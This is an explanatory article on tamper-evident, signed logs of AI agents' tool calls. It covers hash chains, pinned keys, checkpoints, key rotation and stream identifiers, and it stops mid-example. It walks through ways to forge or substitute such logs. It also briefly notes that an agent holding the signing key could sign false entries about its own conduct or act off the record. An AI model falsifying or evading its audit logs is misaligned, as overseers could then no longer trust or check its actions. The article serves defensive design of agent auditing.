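# Verifying signed logs of AI agents' actions with pinned keys and stream identifiers

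## What is a signed log of an agent's actions, and how does it show tampering?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts through other software as well as producing text. It might read a file, query a database or send an email, and each such request to other software is a tool call. A signed log of an agent's actions is a file in which a recording program writes one entry for each tool call, plus a few entries about the log itself, such as its opening and closing. The recording program signs each entry with a cryptographic key and links it to the previous one. Anyone with the file and the right public key can later check whether anybody has altered the file.

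Signed logs use cryptography because the people asking about an agent often have no reason to trust the people answering. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Sahu (2026) asks what an agent did, under whose authority, and whether someone who distrusts the party giving the answer can check it. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. Ordinary application logs don't allow that check because the company running the agent, whose conduct may be in dispute, writes them and can rewrite them.

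Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package by the developer Brian Kuan, describes a customer's security team that asks what a vendor's agent did with the customer's data and receives a paragraph the vendor wrote about itself. Investigators of security incidents have a harder task because agents act fast and in bulk. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes an AI-driven intrusion in which staff had to use language-model agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done. People can't be relied on to spot a changed entry in a log that long, so a program has to detect it.

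### Who writes the log, who checks it, and who might cheat

The agent makes the tool calls. The recorder is the software that writes and signs the log entries. It may be part of the agent's runtime (the software that runs the model and forwards its requests) or separate from it. The operator is the party that runs the agent, and usually the recorder too. The verifier is a program that later checks the log and holds no private key. The caller is the person or program that runs the verifier and supplies the expected values. A caller might be an auditor working for the operator's customer.

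In Sahu's format, an enforcement point next to the agent, rather than the agent itself, signs the log. This separation seems wise, since a model with access to the key could sign false entries about its own conduct. Sahu also requires that the verifier work offline, with only the log and a public key the caller already has. Some auditors work on networks with no outside connection, and others have no reason to trust an online checking service.

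How much protection a signed log gives depends on who wants to falsify it. The weakest adversary has the records but not the signing key. This could be an intruder in the archive where the operator stores old logs, or an employee of the storage provider. They can change any byte of the file but cannot produce a new valid signature.

An adversary who holds the signing key is a much worse threat. Anyone who steals the key, or runs code with the recorder's privileges, can write a well-formed log of events that never happened, or edit the history at some point and re-sign everything from there on. Sahu warns that nothing in the format detects either attack.

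An operator who controls the records, the key and the recorder can keep certain calls out of the log without forging anything, by configuring the recorder to skip them.

A key thief and a dishonest operator can both sign whatever they like, but the entries written before a theft are usually genuine. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect those earlier entries, so that an attacker who captures the logging machine cannot change or destroy them without detection. This does not help if the operator was dishonest from the start, because there are no genuine earlier entries to protect.

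### Hashes, signatures and links

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) describe a function that is easy to compute and for which it is computationally infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. A log can therefore contain the hash of an email instead of the email itself, and nobody can later pass off a different email as the one the agent sent.

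Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the recorder and the verifier have to agree on exactly which bytes to hash. Most of these logs use JSON, a text format of named fields, and two programs can write the same JSON record with its fields in a different order or with different spacing. An entry's canonical bytes are the one byte sequence agreed on to represent it. Sahu produces them by putting the main fields in a fixed order, sorting the field names inside the tool's parameters, and leaving out all whitespace between tokens; other formats have other rules.

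A digital signature is a string computed from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Sahu uses Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message's exact bytes, but not who that holder is.

Signing each entry separately protects its contents but not the number or order of entries. Someone with the file could delete an entry, and every remaining signature would still pass. Long before AI agents, Haber and Stornetta modeled a solution on the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries in order on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so tearing out a page leaves a mark. A digital file has no sewn binding, so they used hashes to link its entries.

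In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, a time-stamping service receives hashes of clients' documents and returns signed, numbered certificates. Each certificate contains the time, the client's identity and the document's hash, along with the same details from the previous request and a hash of the previous certificate's own linking data. To insert a back-dated document for a client, the service would have to find a hash collision, because the certificates issued after that date are already in other clients' hands and contain bits derived from the requests that actually preceded them. A challenger who suspects back-dating can ask the next client for her certificate, then the client after that, and so on for as long as they choose. The only attack Haber and Stornetta did not rule out was to build a whole fake chain, longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

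According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. A newspaper suits this purpose because nobody can recall every copy.

In an agent's log the same construction is a hash chain, a sequence in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Writing $H$ for the hash function, the rule is

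$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i), \qquad \text{where entry}_i \text{ contains } h_{i-1}.$$

Entry 0 has no predecessor, so it contains no previous hash. For every later entry, the bytes that the recorder signs include the previous hash. The signature on entry $i$ therefore covers $h_{i-1}$, which fixes all of entry $i-1$, including $h_{i-2}$. That hash in turn fixes entry $i-2$, and so on down to entry 0. Signing entry $i$ commits the signer to all the entries from 0 to $i$, in that order. A different history could produce the same hash only through a collision.

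Each entry commits to earlier entries, not later ones. The recorder signs entry 3 before entry 4 exists, so the bytes of entry 3 are the same whether or not entry 4 follows.

### Trees and checkpoints

Adding an entry to a hash chain takes little computation, but proving that a particular entry belongs to the log can take a lot of data, because the holder of the log has to supply the hashes of everything between that entry and the end. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calculates that in a log of 80 million events, the proof for a randomly chosen event takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

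Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The logger hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs under a given root, the logger supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up. A tree over 80 million entries has 27 levels, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes. A chain is enough for one agent run with a few hundred tool calls, but the tree's smaller proofs begin to matter when an operator keeps one log for all its agents and an outsider wants to check a single entry.

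Chains and trees both reduce a whole log to one short value, which is the latest hash for a chain or the root for a tree. A checkpoint is a signed statement of that value and the number of entries in the log. It is useful because someone other than the operator has a copy. If a customer holds a checkpoint for a log with six entries and latest hash $h_5$, the operator can no longer present a different set of six entries.

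Crosby and Wallach also treated the logger, which writes and signs every entry, as the adversary. Earlier designs for authenticated data had mostly assumed an honest author whose data was stored on someone else's untrusted machine. An untrusted logger can sign one snapshot on Monday and a contradictory one on Tuesday, and each will look valid on its own. In their design, auditors therefore collect signed snapshots from several sources and demand proof that the older history is the beginning of the newer one. A customer is in the same position as these auditors when an AI company runs both the agent and the recorder.

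### Six entries from one run

For example, a hypothetical deployment agent releases new versions of a company's software. In a run with the identifier "run-0417", it reads a configuration file, queries a database, sends an email and deletes a table. The recorder writes six entries, one for each of these four actions plus an opening and a closing entry.

| Sequence number | Tool or event | Arguments hash covers | Result hash covers | Outcome | Previous hash |
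|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | – | – | log opened | none |
| 1 | read file | path of the configuration file | contents of the file | success | $h_0$ |
| 2 | query database | text of the query | rows returned | success | $h_1$ |
| 3 | send email | recipient, subject and body | mail server's reply | success | $h_2$ |
| 4 | delete table | name of the table | database's reply | success | $h_3$ |
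| 5 | close | – | – | log finished | $h_4$ |

The table omits two fields. Every entry carries the stream identifier "run-0417", which identifies only this log, and ends with a signature over all its other fields. The hash $h_i$ covers the whole entry as written, including the signature, as in Sahu.

The entries hold hashes of the arguments and results rather than the arguments and results themselves. Sahu recommends this for privacy, because operators keep such logs for years and give them to outsiders, who would see anything stored in the entries. The drawback is that an investigator cannot learn what the email said from entry 3 alone. Someone has to produce the email, and the investigator can then use the hash to check that it is the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents a system for controlling what agents may do, in which hashing has another benefit. The system's chain covers hashes of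 the content, so the operator can erase the content itself once a retention period ends, and the chain still verifies.

The example has no time field. Real formats have one, but in Sahu's it is the reading of the recorder's own clock, and Sahu warns against relying on it where an adversary controls the machine. The chain establishes the order of the entries, but not when they were recorded.

### Four alterations by someone without the key

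Suppose an employee of the firm that stores run-0417 wants to alter the log. She has the file but not the signing key. For each entry, the verifier checks that the signature is valid over the canonical bytes, that the previous hash matches the entry immediately before, and that the sequence number is one higher than the last. The table lists the entries at which each check fails.

| Alteration | Signature check | Link check | Sequence check |
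|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 4 so that "delete table" becomes "read table" | 4 | 5 | passes |
| Delete entry 4 | passes | 5 | 5 |
| Insert a forged entry, numbered 3, between 2 and 3 | the forged entry | the real 3 | the real 3 |
| Swap entries 3 and 4 | passes | 4, 3 and 5 | 4, 3 and 5 |

The edit fails two checks because the signature on entry 4 and the copy of $h_4$ inside entry 5 both depended on entry 4's original bytes. Sahu includes this case in the draft's test data for programmers, where replacing the user name "alice" with "mallory" in the first of two records produces a signature failure at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

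She can repair the link by computing the hash of her edited entry 4 and writing it into entry 5. The link check then passes, but the signature on entry 5 now fails too, because the recorder's signature covers the previous hash. In a longer log she would have to go on to entry 6, and every repair would require another signature that she cannot make.

A hash chain without signatures offers little protection, because anyone who changes a record can recompute all the hashes that follow. *aiAuthZ* secures its audit table with a hash chain and acknowledges that someone with enough privileges to rewrite the entire table can escape detection unless a copy of the latest hash is kept externally. Help Net Security notes the same weakness in Kuan's package, where a person can delete a day's records, recompute the chain, and end up with a consistent file.

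Sahu's format lets a recorder add fields, such as labels, that the signature does not cover. The next line's hash covers them, so editing one breaks the link to the next line but leaves every signature intact. The last line of a log has no line after it, so an edit to an unsigned field there would go unnoticed. Anything that matters as evidence therefore belongs in the signed fields.

After she deletes entry 4, all the remaining signatures still pass because she has not changed the entries they cover. The deletion is detectable because entry 5 contains $h_4$ but now follows entry 3, whose hash is $h_3$. Renumbering entry 5 and correcting its previous hash would break its signature. Deleting entry 0 is also detectable, because entry 1 would then come first, and it contains a previous hash, which a first entry must not have. But if she deletes entries 4 and 5 from the end, the file is identical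 to the one that existed after the email was sent, so every check in the table passes. Detecting this requires information from outside the log.

Suppose she wants to insert an entry that shows a manager approving the email. She can give it the correct number and the correct previous hash, since she can compute $h_2$ from the file. The correct signature is the only part she cannot supply. She could sign with her own key, but that works only if the verifier accepts whatever key it finds in the file.

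She might have more success copying a genuine entry. If she inserts a second copy of entry 2 right after the first, the copy has a valid signature, and the $h_2$ in the real entry 3 still matches the entry before it. Only the copy fails verification, because it contains $h_1$ instead of $h_2$ and repeats the number 2. A verifier that checked only signatures would accept this file and report two database queries when the agent made one.

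Swapping two entries shows most clearly why entries need to be linked. Suppose the email warned colleagues that the table was about to disappear. If the employee swaps entries 3 and 4, the warning seems to have been sent too late. All six signatures still pass, because no byte inside any entry has changed. But entry 4 now follows entry 2, entry 3 follows entry 4, and entry 5 follows entry 3, and the hash stored in each of these entries no longer matches the entry before it.

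The sequence check catches nothing in these cases that the link check misses, but sequence numbers help with diagnosis. An investigator who finds a broken link at entry 5 knows that something is wrong there, and if the numbers jump from 3 to 5 between two validly signed entries, she also knows that exactly one entry is missing. Sahu left sequence numbers out of the format and lists their absence as an open issue, because links alone cannot distinguish a gap from a duplicate. *aiAuthZ* numbers its rows, and its verifier reports the first break and its type: a gap in the sequence, a mismatch with the predecessor, or a row that no longer matches its own hash.

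### Tamper-evident, complete, and covering everything

The methods described so far detect tampering but don't prevent it. Signatures could not have stopped the storage firm's employee from deleting the whole file. Sahu cautions implementers to claim that their logs are tamper-evident, never that they are tamper-proof. Crosby and Wallach had already made the same distinction, arguing that because one cannot practically prevent a party from destroying or altering digital records in its own custody, the realistic aim is to make alterations detectable.

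A signed log reveals tampering only if someone audits it. Crosby and Wallach argue that if a logger knows nobody will ever audit a particular snapshot, it can tamper freely with the events under that snapshot, and the log is then not tamper-evident in any useful sense. They therefore count auditing as part of the system's overhead. Signing every entry gives little protection against undetected tampering if the operator never gives anyone a checkpoint.

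The chain alone gives almost no protection against the operator, since the operator can re-sign whatever it changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring evidence about agents in a blockchain, says that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may offer tamper evidence but still requires trusting the operator. According to Help Net Security, Kuan's solution is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the operator runs the witness itself, no one else gains any assurance. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he hopes to fund his work by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument is sound regardless.

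A witness can establish that the log is complete, meaning that the caller has every signed entry up to the log's authenticated end. Full coverage is a further property, which requires that every action the agent took received an entry. People often confuse the two, but a log can have either one without the other. Suppose that between the query and the email, the agent in run-0417 also copied the database rows to an outside server, and the recorder, through a bug or by design, did not log the copy. The log still has six entries with valid signatures and unbroken links, and it matches the witness's checkpoint, so it is complete but lacks full coverage. If instead the recorder captured every call but the operator hands over only entries 0 to 3, coverage was full but the caller's log is incomplete.

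Sahu says the format supports the claim that nobody has altered the log since the recorder wrote it, but not that the log shows everything the agent did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit. Omitting an action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint over them, so an agent that misbehaved off the record leaves the same evidence as one that behaved.

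The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own runtime kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28. The sample is small and the researchers chose the faults, but the proof would lead us to expect this result, since a hash chain protects whatever the recorder records, true or false.

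*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes from this that showing an agent broke its rules can require less evidence than showing it kept them. One authenticated entry, compared with a full list of what the agent had permission to do, can be enough to show a violation. For example, if run-0417 had no permission to delete tables, entry 4 would be enough. Showing that the agent kept its rules requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

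## Why must the verifier bring its own key?

Entry 4 of run-0417 can't show that the agent broke its rules unless the recorder signed it. The storage firm's employee could not alter that entry because she could not sign as the recorder. But she can throw away all the recorder's signatures and sign the whole log with her own key.

### A forgery that passes every internal check

Suppose the file for run-0417 contains the six entries alongside the public key for checking them. The employee generates a new Ed25519 key pair, which takes a fraction of a second on a laptop. She replaces the signature on entry 0 with her own and hashes the result to get a new value, $h'_0$. She writes $h'_0$ into entry 1, signs and hashes that, and continues the same way through the file. At entry 4 she also changes "delete table" to "read table" and substitutes the hash of a plausible reply. After signing entry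 5, she replaces the recorder's public key in the file with her own.

A verifier that takes the key from the file now finds six valid signatures, five matching links and consecutive numbers from 0 to 5. Every check passes because the forger has rebuilt everything the checks compare. If the file also contained a signed checkpoint, she could re-sign that too.

A signature check takes a public key $pk$, a message $m$ and a signature $s$. Ed25519 makes it infeasible, for a *given* $pk$, to produce a valid $s$ on a new message without the matching private key. It offers no protection when the forger chooses $pk$, because she can invent any history and supply a key under which it verifies. A forged file therefore passes as easily as a genuine one, and longer keys or a better hash function would not help.

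A passing result shows only that a single, unidentified key-holder signed all six entries. As Sahu remarks, a verifier that stops there has only confirmed that an adversary is internally consistent.

The remedy is a pinned key, which is a public key that the caller obtains independently of the log. The verifier accepts only signatures that match this key. If the auditor gives the verifier the recorder's real key, all of the employee's signatures fail, starting with entry 0.

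The verifier has to check the key in every entry against the pinned key. In Sahu's format each line carries its own copy of the public key, and the procedure compares each copy with the expected one. If a verifier compared only the first, the employee could keep the genuine entries 0 to 2 and sign her own versions of 3, 4 and 5 with her own key. Her entry 3 would contain the correct $h_2$, so the links would still be valid.

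### A bundle with its own key and its own verifier

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a format that puts everything needed for checking in one file. Its full name is Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, but the document is an individual's Internet-Draft. A bundle is a compressed archive that contains the log, some metadata, a signature, the signer's public key and a Python script. The recipient unpacks it and runs the script, which recomputes the hash chain. The script may then use the bundled key to check a single signature over a hash of all the entries' hashes.

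The employee could forge this more easily than run-0417, since she needs only one new signature. She could also replace the script with one that prints the success message whatever the log contains. Stone suggests that organizations whose policies forbid running bundled scripts use a separately distributed verifier. That protects against a doctored script, but Stone describes the two programs as functionally identical, so the separate one presumably trusts the bundled key too.

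An attacker may not need a key at all. Signatures are optional in AIVS, and its verification script skips the signature check if the recipient's computer lacks a particular cryptography library. The script can still exit with the code for success, but the recipient is then relying only on the hash chain, which anyone can recompute.

In the draft's security section, Stone acknowledges that the key in the bundle is "self-asserted" and recommends a separate trust registry, or signed credentials, for anyone who needs to know whose key it is. Yet the draft's table of threats lists impersonation of an agent as mitigated by the signature, which is true only if the recipient has compared the key with one from elsewhere. Stone's smaller format, AIVS-Micro, is an attestation of about 200 bytes concerning one web page. It handles this better because it leaves the key out, and its verification procedure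 takes the signer's public key as a separate input.

AIVS has another weakness that pinning would not fix. The hash of each entry covers the tool's name and the time but not the inputs or outputs, because Stone wants operators to be able to redact and shorten them. If run-0417 were an AIVS bundle, the employee could change the record of which table the agent deleted, and the recorder's genuine signature would remain valid. Stone also claims that storing the source of any JavaScript the agent ran gives cryptographic proof of what ran, but that source is an input, so the hash does not cover it. A signed hash of the inputs, like the one in run-0417's entries, would solve this.

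### How strict the rule should be

Sahu calls the comparison with a trust anchor (here, the pinned key) "not optional" and requires the caller to get the anchor through a channel independent of the log. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an Internet-Draft for a similar format, is more permissive. The verifier looks up the key itself and can return VALID even if the caller pinned nothing. Msebenzi explains that VALID then means only that the log is consistent under the key presented, not that any particular party signed it. The verifier must report which key it used and where it found that key. If the caller supplies pinned keys and the log's key is not among them, the verifier returns INVALID.

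Sahu's rule is safer because a script that processes hundreds of logs will probably check only the verdict, even though a careful auditor will read the line that names the key. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft about registries that keep logs for AI agents, sets a compromise rule that the verifier must not return any verdict better than "unanchored" if every key in a check came from the file under test.

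The history of that draft shows how easy the mistake is to make. Two outside parties audited its reference verifier within a day, one by reading the code and the other by running it. Each found a different place where the verifier checked a signature against a key carried in the file. The developers then found the same fault in the check of the registry's signature, which occurred when a user ran the verifier in the default way its documentation described.

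### Where the caller can get the key

The operator can give the auditor the key before the run, perhaps in an appendix to their contract. An Ed25519 public key is 64 hexadecimal characters, so two people can compare it over the phone. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 design allowed a similar check. The logging machine had to commit to its starting key in an opening message before logging began, and staff could confirm that message by reading about 22 digits over the phone.

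Handing over the key directly is reliable only if the auditor knows who is supplying it and the key really is the recorder's. An operator who supplies a key after a dispute has begun could have just generated it and re-signed the whole log. Supplying the key in advance prevents this, but the operator can still rewrite the log and sign it with the agreed key, so pinning only makes the log harder for a dishonest operator to disown.

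An auditor who deals with several recorders needs a set of pinned keys. *chain* (2026), a Go package for signing and checking agents' logs, calls this set a keyring and counts only signatures made with keys in it. This assumes that the caller keeps the keyring current and narrow. If it contains the keys of twelve recorders, any of them could sign a log labelled run-0417 and pass the key check. Even with the right key, the check cannot distinguish run-0417 from another run by the same recorder, so logs also need stream identifiers.

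Operators with many customers may prefer to publish their keys. Msebenzi uses the JSON Web Key Set, a standard file format for listing public keys with their identifiers, and requires operators to host the file at a location they control. The caller assumes that the web domain belongs to the operator and that no intruder has replaced the file. Msebenzi also forbids operators to rely on a software vendor's key set, yet the accompanying software uses its developer's key set unless the operator changes the setting.

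The caller must also learn the website's address from somewhere other than the log. A record in Msebenzi's format can include the address among its signed fields, so nobody can change the address in a genuine record without breaking its signature. But the employee signs her forged log herself and can name her own site. The verifier would then fetch her key from that site, and the forged log would pass verification.

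Following an address from an unverified file also puts the auditor's own network at risk. The forger could name an internal server, and a verifier running behind the auditor's firewall would contact it. Msebenzi therefore limits the verifier to encrypted connections on the standard port and to named hosts with public addresses. The verifier may follow at most one redirect, within the same site, and must limit the download's time and size. If the fetch fails, the verifier must report that it cannot check the log, and may not try another source of keys. Otherwise an attacker who could block the website might steer the verifier to a key that was never named in the record.

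Trust on first use requires no contact in advance. The verifier stores the first key it receives and refuses to continue if the key later changes without explanation. *The Agent Record* permits this for witnesses that check a registry's checkpoints. The method assumes that the first contact was genuine, which is reasonable for a customer who has received logs every week for a year. It does not help an auditor who opens one log after an incident, because that first contact is the one in dispute. If the employee's forgery arrived first, the verifier would then reject the genuine log.

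A verifier can compute the key directly from some identifiers. *chain* supports these self-certifying identifiers, and a verifier can read one from the record before checking any signature. The verifier doesn't need to reach a website, and nobody can reassign the identifier to another key. But the caller must already know which identifier to expect. If the verifier derives the key from whatever identifier the record contains, the forger again chooses the key.

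### Key identifiers and thumbprints

An ordinary key identifier is a label, such as "deploy-key-2", that helps the verifier find the right key in a set. The label does not depend on the key's bytes, so someone can attach it to a different key later. If a published set has two keys under one label, Msebenzi's verifier must report that it cannot check the log rather than choose between them.

A thumbprint is a hash of the key itself. For an Ed25519 key, the standard method writes the curve, the key type and the key's value as a small JSON object, with the fields in a fixed order and no spaces, and hashes the result:

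$$t = H(\text{canonical bytes of } pk).$$

A different key has a different thumbprint unless someone finds a hash collision. An auditor can therefore pin the thumbprint instead of the key.

The signed fields in Msebenzi's current record version include both the label and the thumbprint. The verifier finds a key by its label, computes the key's thumbprint, compares it with the one in the record, and only then checks the signature. Msebenzi uses this order because an intruder might replace the key on the operator's website. If she then re-signed the log with her own key but left the old thumbprint in the entries, the signature check alone would pass, since her key verifies her own signatures.

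A verifier that requires both checks to pass will reject this log in either order. Checking the thumbprint first protects against a program that stops at a good signature, and makes failures easier to diagnose. Suppose the log is genuine and only the key on the website has changed. A verifier that starts with the signature reports a bad signature, so the investigator suspects the log. If it starts with the thumbprint, it reports that the key is not the one named in the log, and the investigator looks at the website.

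A more careful intruder would write her own thumbprint into the forged entries, and both checks would pass. Checking the thumbprint inside the log catches mix-ups and careless substitutions, but the caller needs a thumbprint from outside the log to detect that someone has re-signed all of it.

### Replacing and revoking keys

Operators also rotate their keys, replacing old ones with new ones from time to time. Rotation doesn't break the hash chain, because its links depend on the entries and not on which key signed them, but it may leave the auditor without the keys needed to check old logs. In *chain*, adding a new key under an existing identifier replaces the old key, and removing a key revokes it. Either way, even honest logs signed with the old key stop verifying, because the keyring's interface can't record that a key was good until a certain date. Msebenzi instead tells operators to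 keep old public keys in the published set for as long as anyone may need to check the records those keys signed. Operators must also publish each new key before using it, or honest records will fail verification for a while.

An auditor who pinned the old key needs a reason to accept the new one. A signature made with the new key alone is not enough, since anyone can generate a key and announce it. If the announcement is signed only with the old key, it could name a key whose owner never agreed to the change. For witnesses' keys, *The Agent Record* recommends using both keys to sign a message containing the witness's identifier, the two keys and a counter that rises with each change. An auditor who has the old key can check this message and move the pin to the new one.

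*The Agent Record* requires the registry to log every binding of a key to an agent, every rotation and every revocation. The registry must also record who or what holds each key, such as the agent, its platform or a hardware security module. If the platform holds the key, a valid signature cannot show whether the agent or the platform produced the message.

A revocation is a notice to stop trusting a key's signatures from some point on. The draft recommends signing the revocation with the key being revoked. If only the registry authorized a revocation, the draft requires the registry to label it as the weaker form. A thief who stole the key could also sign a revocation, but people would then stop trusting the stolen key, which is what the owner wants.

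An owner who has lost the key altogether cannot sign anything, so the draft allows recovery only through an arrangement the registry logged before the loss, such as an offline key, a group of key-holders or a signed commitment to a successor. Without one, the registry may not present a new key as a cryptographic continuation of the old identity. The rule is harsh on honest owners, but an impostor would also claim to have lost the key and need a new one.

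### Which entries remain credible after a theft

Suppose run-0417 took place on Monday, and that evening the operator sent the auditor a checkpoint covering all six entries. On Wednesday a thief copied the recorder's private key. The operator noticed on Friday and published a revocation. The pinned key does not help, because the thief's signatures verify under it. She can rewrite Monday's log as easily as Thursday's and put any time she likes in the entries.

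| Entry | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Dated Monday and covered by the checkpoint received on Monday | The recorder signed it before the theft |
| Dated Monday, but nobody outside the operator saw it before Thursday | The thief may have written it |
| Dated Thursday and received on Thursday | Either the recorder or the thief signed it |
| First received after the revocation, whatever its date | The signature carries no weight |

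With ordinary signatures, then, the theft of a signing key casts doubt even on entries the recorder wrote long before, unless an outside party can show that they already existed. *aiAuthZ* returns its latest hash on request, so an operator can save this checkpoint in storage that blocks later changes or in a public append-only log, instead of handing it to the auditor personally.

In *The Agent Record*, the registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes and independent witnesses countersign it. The draft claims that because the registry also logs revocations, anyone can permanently decide whether a signature came before or after a revocation. This holds only for events that reached the registry. If a signature is in an unregistered file, the auditor can only say that it turned up late.

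Nobody can tell the thief's signatures from the recorder's if they were made between the key's theft and its revocation. According to the draft, operators can shorten this period but not eliminate it. Investigators often don't know when the theft happened, so the cautious assumption is that the period began at the last moment when the key was certainly safe.

### Keys that change as the log grows

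Forward-secure logging protects old entries even if nobody outside has received a checkpoint since the log opened. The recorder keeps replacing its secret key and destroying the old one, so a thief finds only the current key. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied the idea to access logs on machines that intruders might break into. Schneier and Kelsey published a journal version of their own design in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

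Schneier and Kelsey use a message authentication code, or MAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Unlike a signature, a MAC requires the same secret for making it and for checking it. Before the first entry, the logging machine shares a starting key $A_0$ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry $j$ it computes the latest value of the hash chain, $Y_j$, and then

$$Z_j = \text{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j),$$

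leaving out a fixed label that the real design adds to the hash. It stores $Z_j$ with the entry and overwrites $A_j$ with $A_{j+1}$.

Suppose an intruder takes over the recorder of run-0417 just after entry 2 and finds $A_3$ in memory. She can compute $A_4$ and $A_5$ from it and write whatever she likes as entries 3, 4 and 5. To falsify entry 2 she would need $A_2$, which she could get from $A_3$ only by inverting the hash function. The trusted machine has $A_0$, so it can recompute every key and detect any change to entries 0 to 2. If she breaks in before the recorder has replaced $A_2$, she can falsify entry 2 as well. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the compromised machine writes.

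The design depends on no copy of the old keys surviving. This is hard to guarantee for an agent in a virtual machine, because a snapshot of the machine's memory from the start of the run would contain $A_0$.

Anyone who has $A_0$ can also forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey therefore leave it with the trusted machine, and less trusted verifiers have to ask that machine to check the log for them. An operator and a customer in a dispute may not have a machine they both trust, and if the customer held $A_0$, the operator could accuse the customer of forging the evidence. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) builds on the earlier designs by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, so a verifier can check the log without holding a secret that would let it write one.

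Forward security is also available in current software. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* describes a platform that seals its system logs at intervals with a changing key and checks them hourly and at every start. A separate verification key allows offline checks. But the seals are a type of MAC, so anyone with the verification key should be able to forge them. Ghaf keeps a backup of that key in shared storage, so an intruder who reached that storage could probably forge seals.

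Sahu and Msebenzi use ordinary Ed25519 signatures, whose keys don't change as the log grows. An operator could get part of the benefit by generating a new key pair for each run and deleting the private key after the recorder signs the closing entry. A long-term key on another machine would sign each run's public key, and the auditor would pin the long-term key. A thief who broke into the recorder on Wednesday would find no key there that could re-sign Monday's log.

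## How does the verifier know that it was given the right log?

A recorder normally signs many runs with the same key, so the verifier cannot use the pinned key to tell one run from another. Suppose a customer's database has lost a table, and the customer's auditor asks the operator for the log of run-0417. The operator sends the log of run-0416 instead. In that run, the same agent read its configuration file, queried the database and stopped. The log has four entries, none of which records a deletion.

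The verifier finds four valid signatures under the pinned key, three matching links and consecutive numbers from 0 to 3. These results are correct because the recorder wrote this log and nobody has altered it, but the log describes a different run.

A substitution like this requires no private key. The storage firm's employee could rename a file, or a clerk could attach the wrong one by mistake. To detect it, the auditor must give the verifier the expected stream identifier, "run-0417", in advance. The verifier compares that with the identifier in the signed entries, finds "run-0416" in entry 0, and rejects the log.

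### Three checks on the name

This comparison is only useful if the name applies to the whole log and nobody could have changed the name. The verifier has to check that every entry contains the same stream name, that the first entry is cryptographically bound to that name, and that the name is the one the caller expected. Each file in the table has valid signatures and links but fails exactly one of these checks.

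| File supplied as run-0417 | Same name throughout | First entry bound to the name | Expected name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of run-0416, unaltered | passes | passes | fails |
| Log of run-0416, relabelled "run-0417" in an unsigned header that holds the only copy of the name | passes | fails | passes |
| Log of run-0417, continued by the recorder with entries from run-0418 | fails | passes | passes |

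If the name appears only in an unsigned header, the employee can relabel the log with a text editor, and it will match the expected name. She can't do this in the format that run-0417 uses, because the recorder's signature on entry 0 covers the stream identifier. Every later entry commits to entry 0, so the identifier is bound to the whole chain.

A crash could produce the mixed log. Suppose the recorder stopped before writing the closing entry of run-0417, then restarted and continued the same chain with entries for run-0418. A verifier that read the name only in entry 0 would attribute both runs' actions to run-0417. *chain* rejects such a log and reports a stream mismatch. Someone without the key could not join two logs this way because the links would break, so this check mostly catches faults in the recorder.

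### A format with no name to compare

The signed fields in Sahu's format record the action's identifier, type and parameters, whether it succeeded, the time, the agent and user, and the previous hash. None of them identifies the log. The first line has no previous hash, and each action's identifier only has to be unique within its log. A verifier can therefore follow Sahu's whole procedure, including the comparison with the pinned key, and accept run-0416 as run-0417.

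An operator could identify a log's run without changing the format by writing an opening entry with the run's name in its signed parameters. The operator and the auditor would have to agree on where to find the name, because an ordinary verifier wouldn't look for it. Putting the name in an extra unsigned field would be less safe, and Sahu tells verifiers to ignore fields they don't recognize.

The hash of the first line could also serve as the log's name. If the operator sends the customer that hash when the run begins, another log can't be substituted later, because its first line would have a different hash. For future work, Sahu lists a more general solution, a signed checkpoint that also names the chain.

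### Building the name into the first link

Msebenzi's format includes a session identifier in the signed fields of every record, and also uses it to compute the first link. Entry 0 has no predecessor to hash, so its previous-hash field contains

$$p_0 = H(\text{JCS}(\{\text{v}: v,\ \text{session\_id}: s,\ \text{marker}: \text{"genesis"}\})).$$

Here $v$ is the version of the record format and $s$ is the session identifier. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, is a standard way of turning a JSON object into canonical bytes. A log for another session has a different $s$, so its first link is different. The verifier must use the version in the record that opened the chain rather than the version it writes itself. Otherwise, the first link of older logs would fail the check after every format upgrade.

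A simpler rule would join the three values into one string and hash that. Msebenzi forbids this because the string doesn't show where one value ends and the next begins. Version "x/0" with session "123" gives

"x/0" + "123" + "genesis" = "x/0123genesis",

and version "x/01" with session "23" gives

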